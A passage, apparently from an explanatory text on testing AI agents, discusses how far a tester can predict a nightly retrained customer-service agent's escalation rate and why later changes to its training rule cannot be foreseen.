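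| Nightly retraining, with sampling at T = 1 | After six nights, it would escalate between 7% and 46% of such messages | How satisfied customers would be, and so where in that range it would end up |

Most entries in the middle column are conditional, and they are useful. A tester could have found the problem with the "4 of 4 false" tally on Monday, before it harmed any customer.

The table leaves out changes the staff might make to the training rule. If they decide in June to reward the agent for keeping refunds low, its later behavior will depend on a rule that nobody had written on Monday. Even a tester with unlimited computing power and a perfect copy of the agent could not have worked out that behavior.
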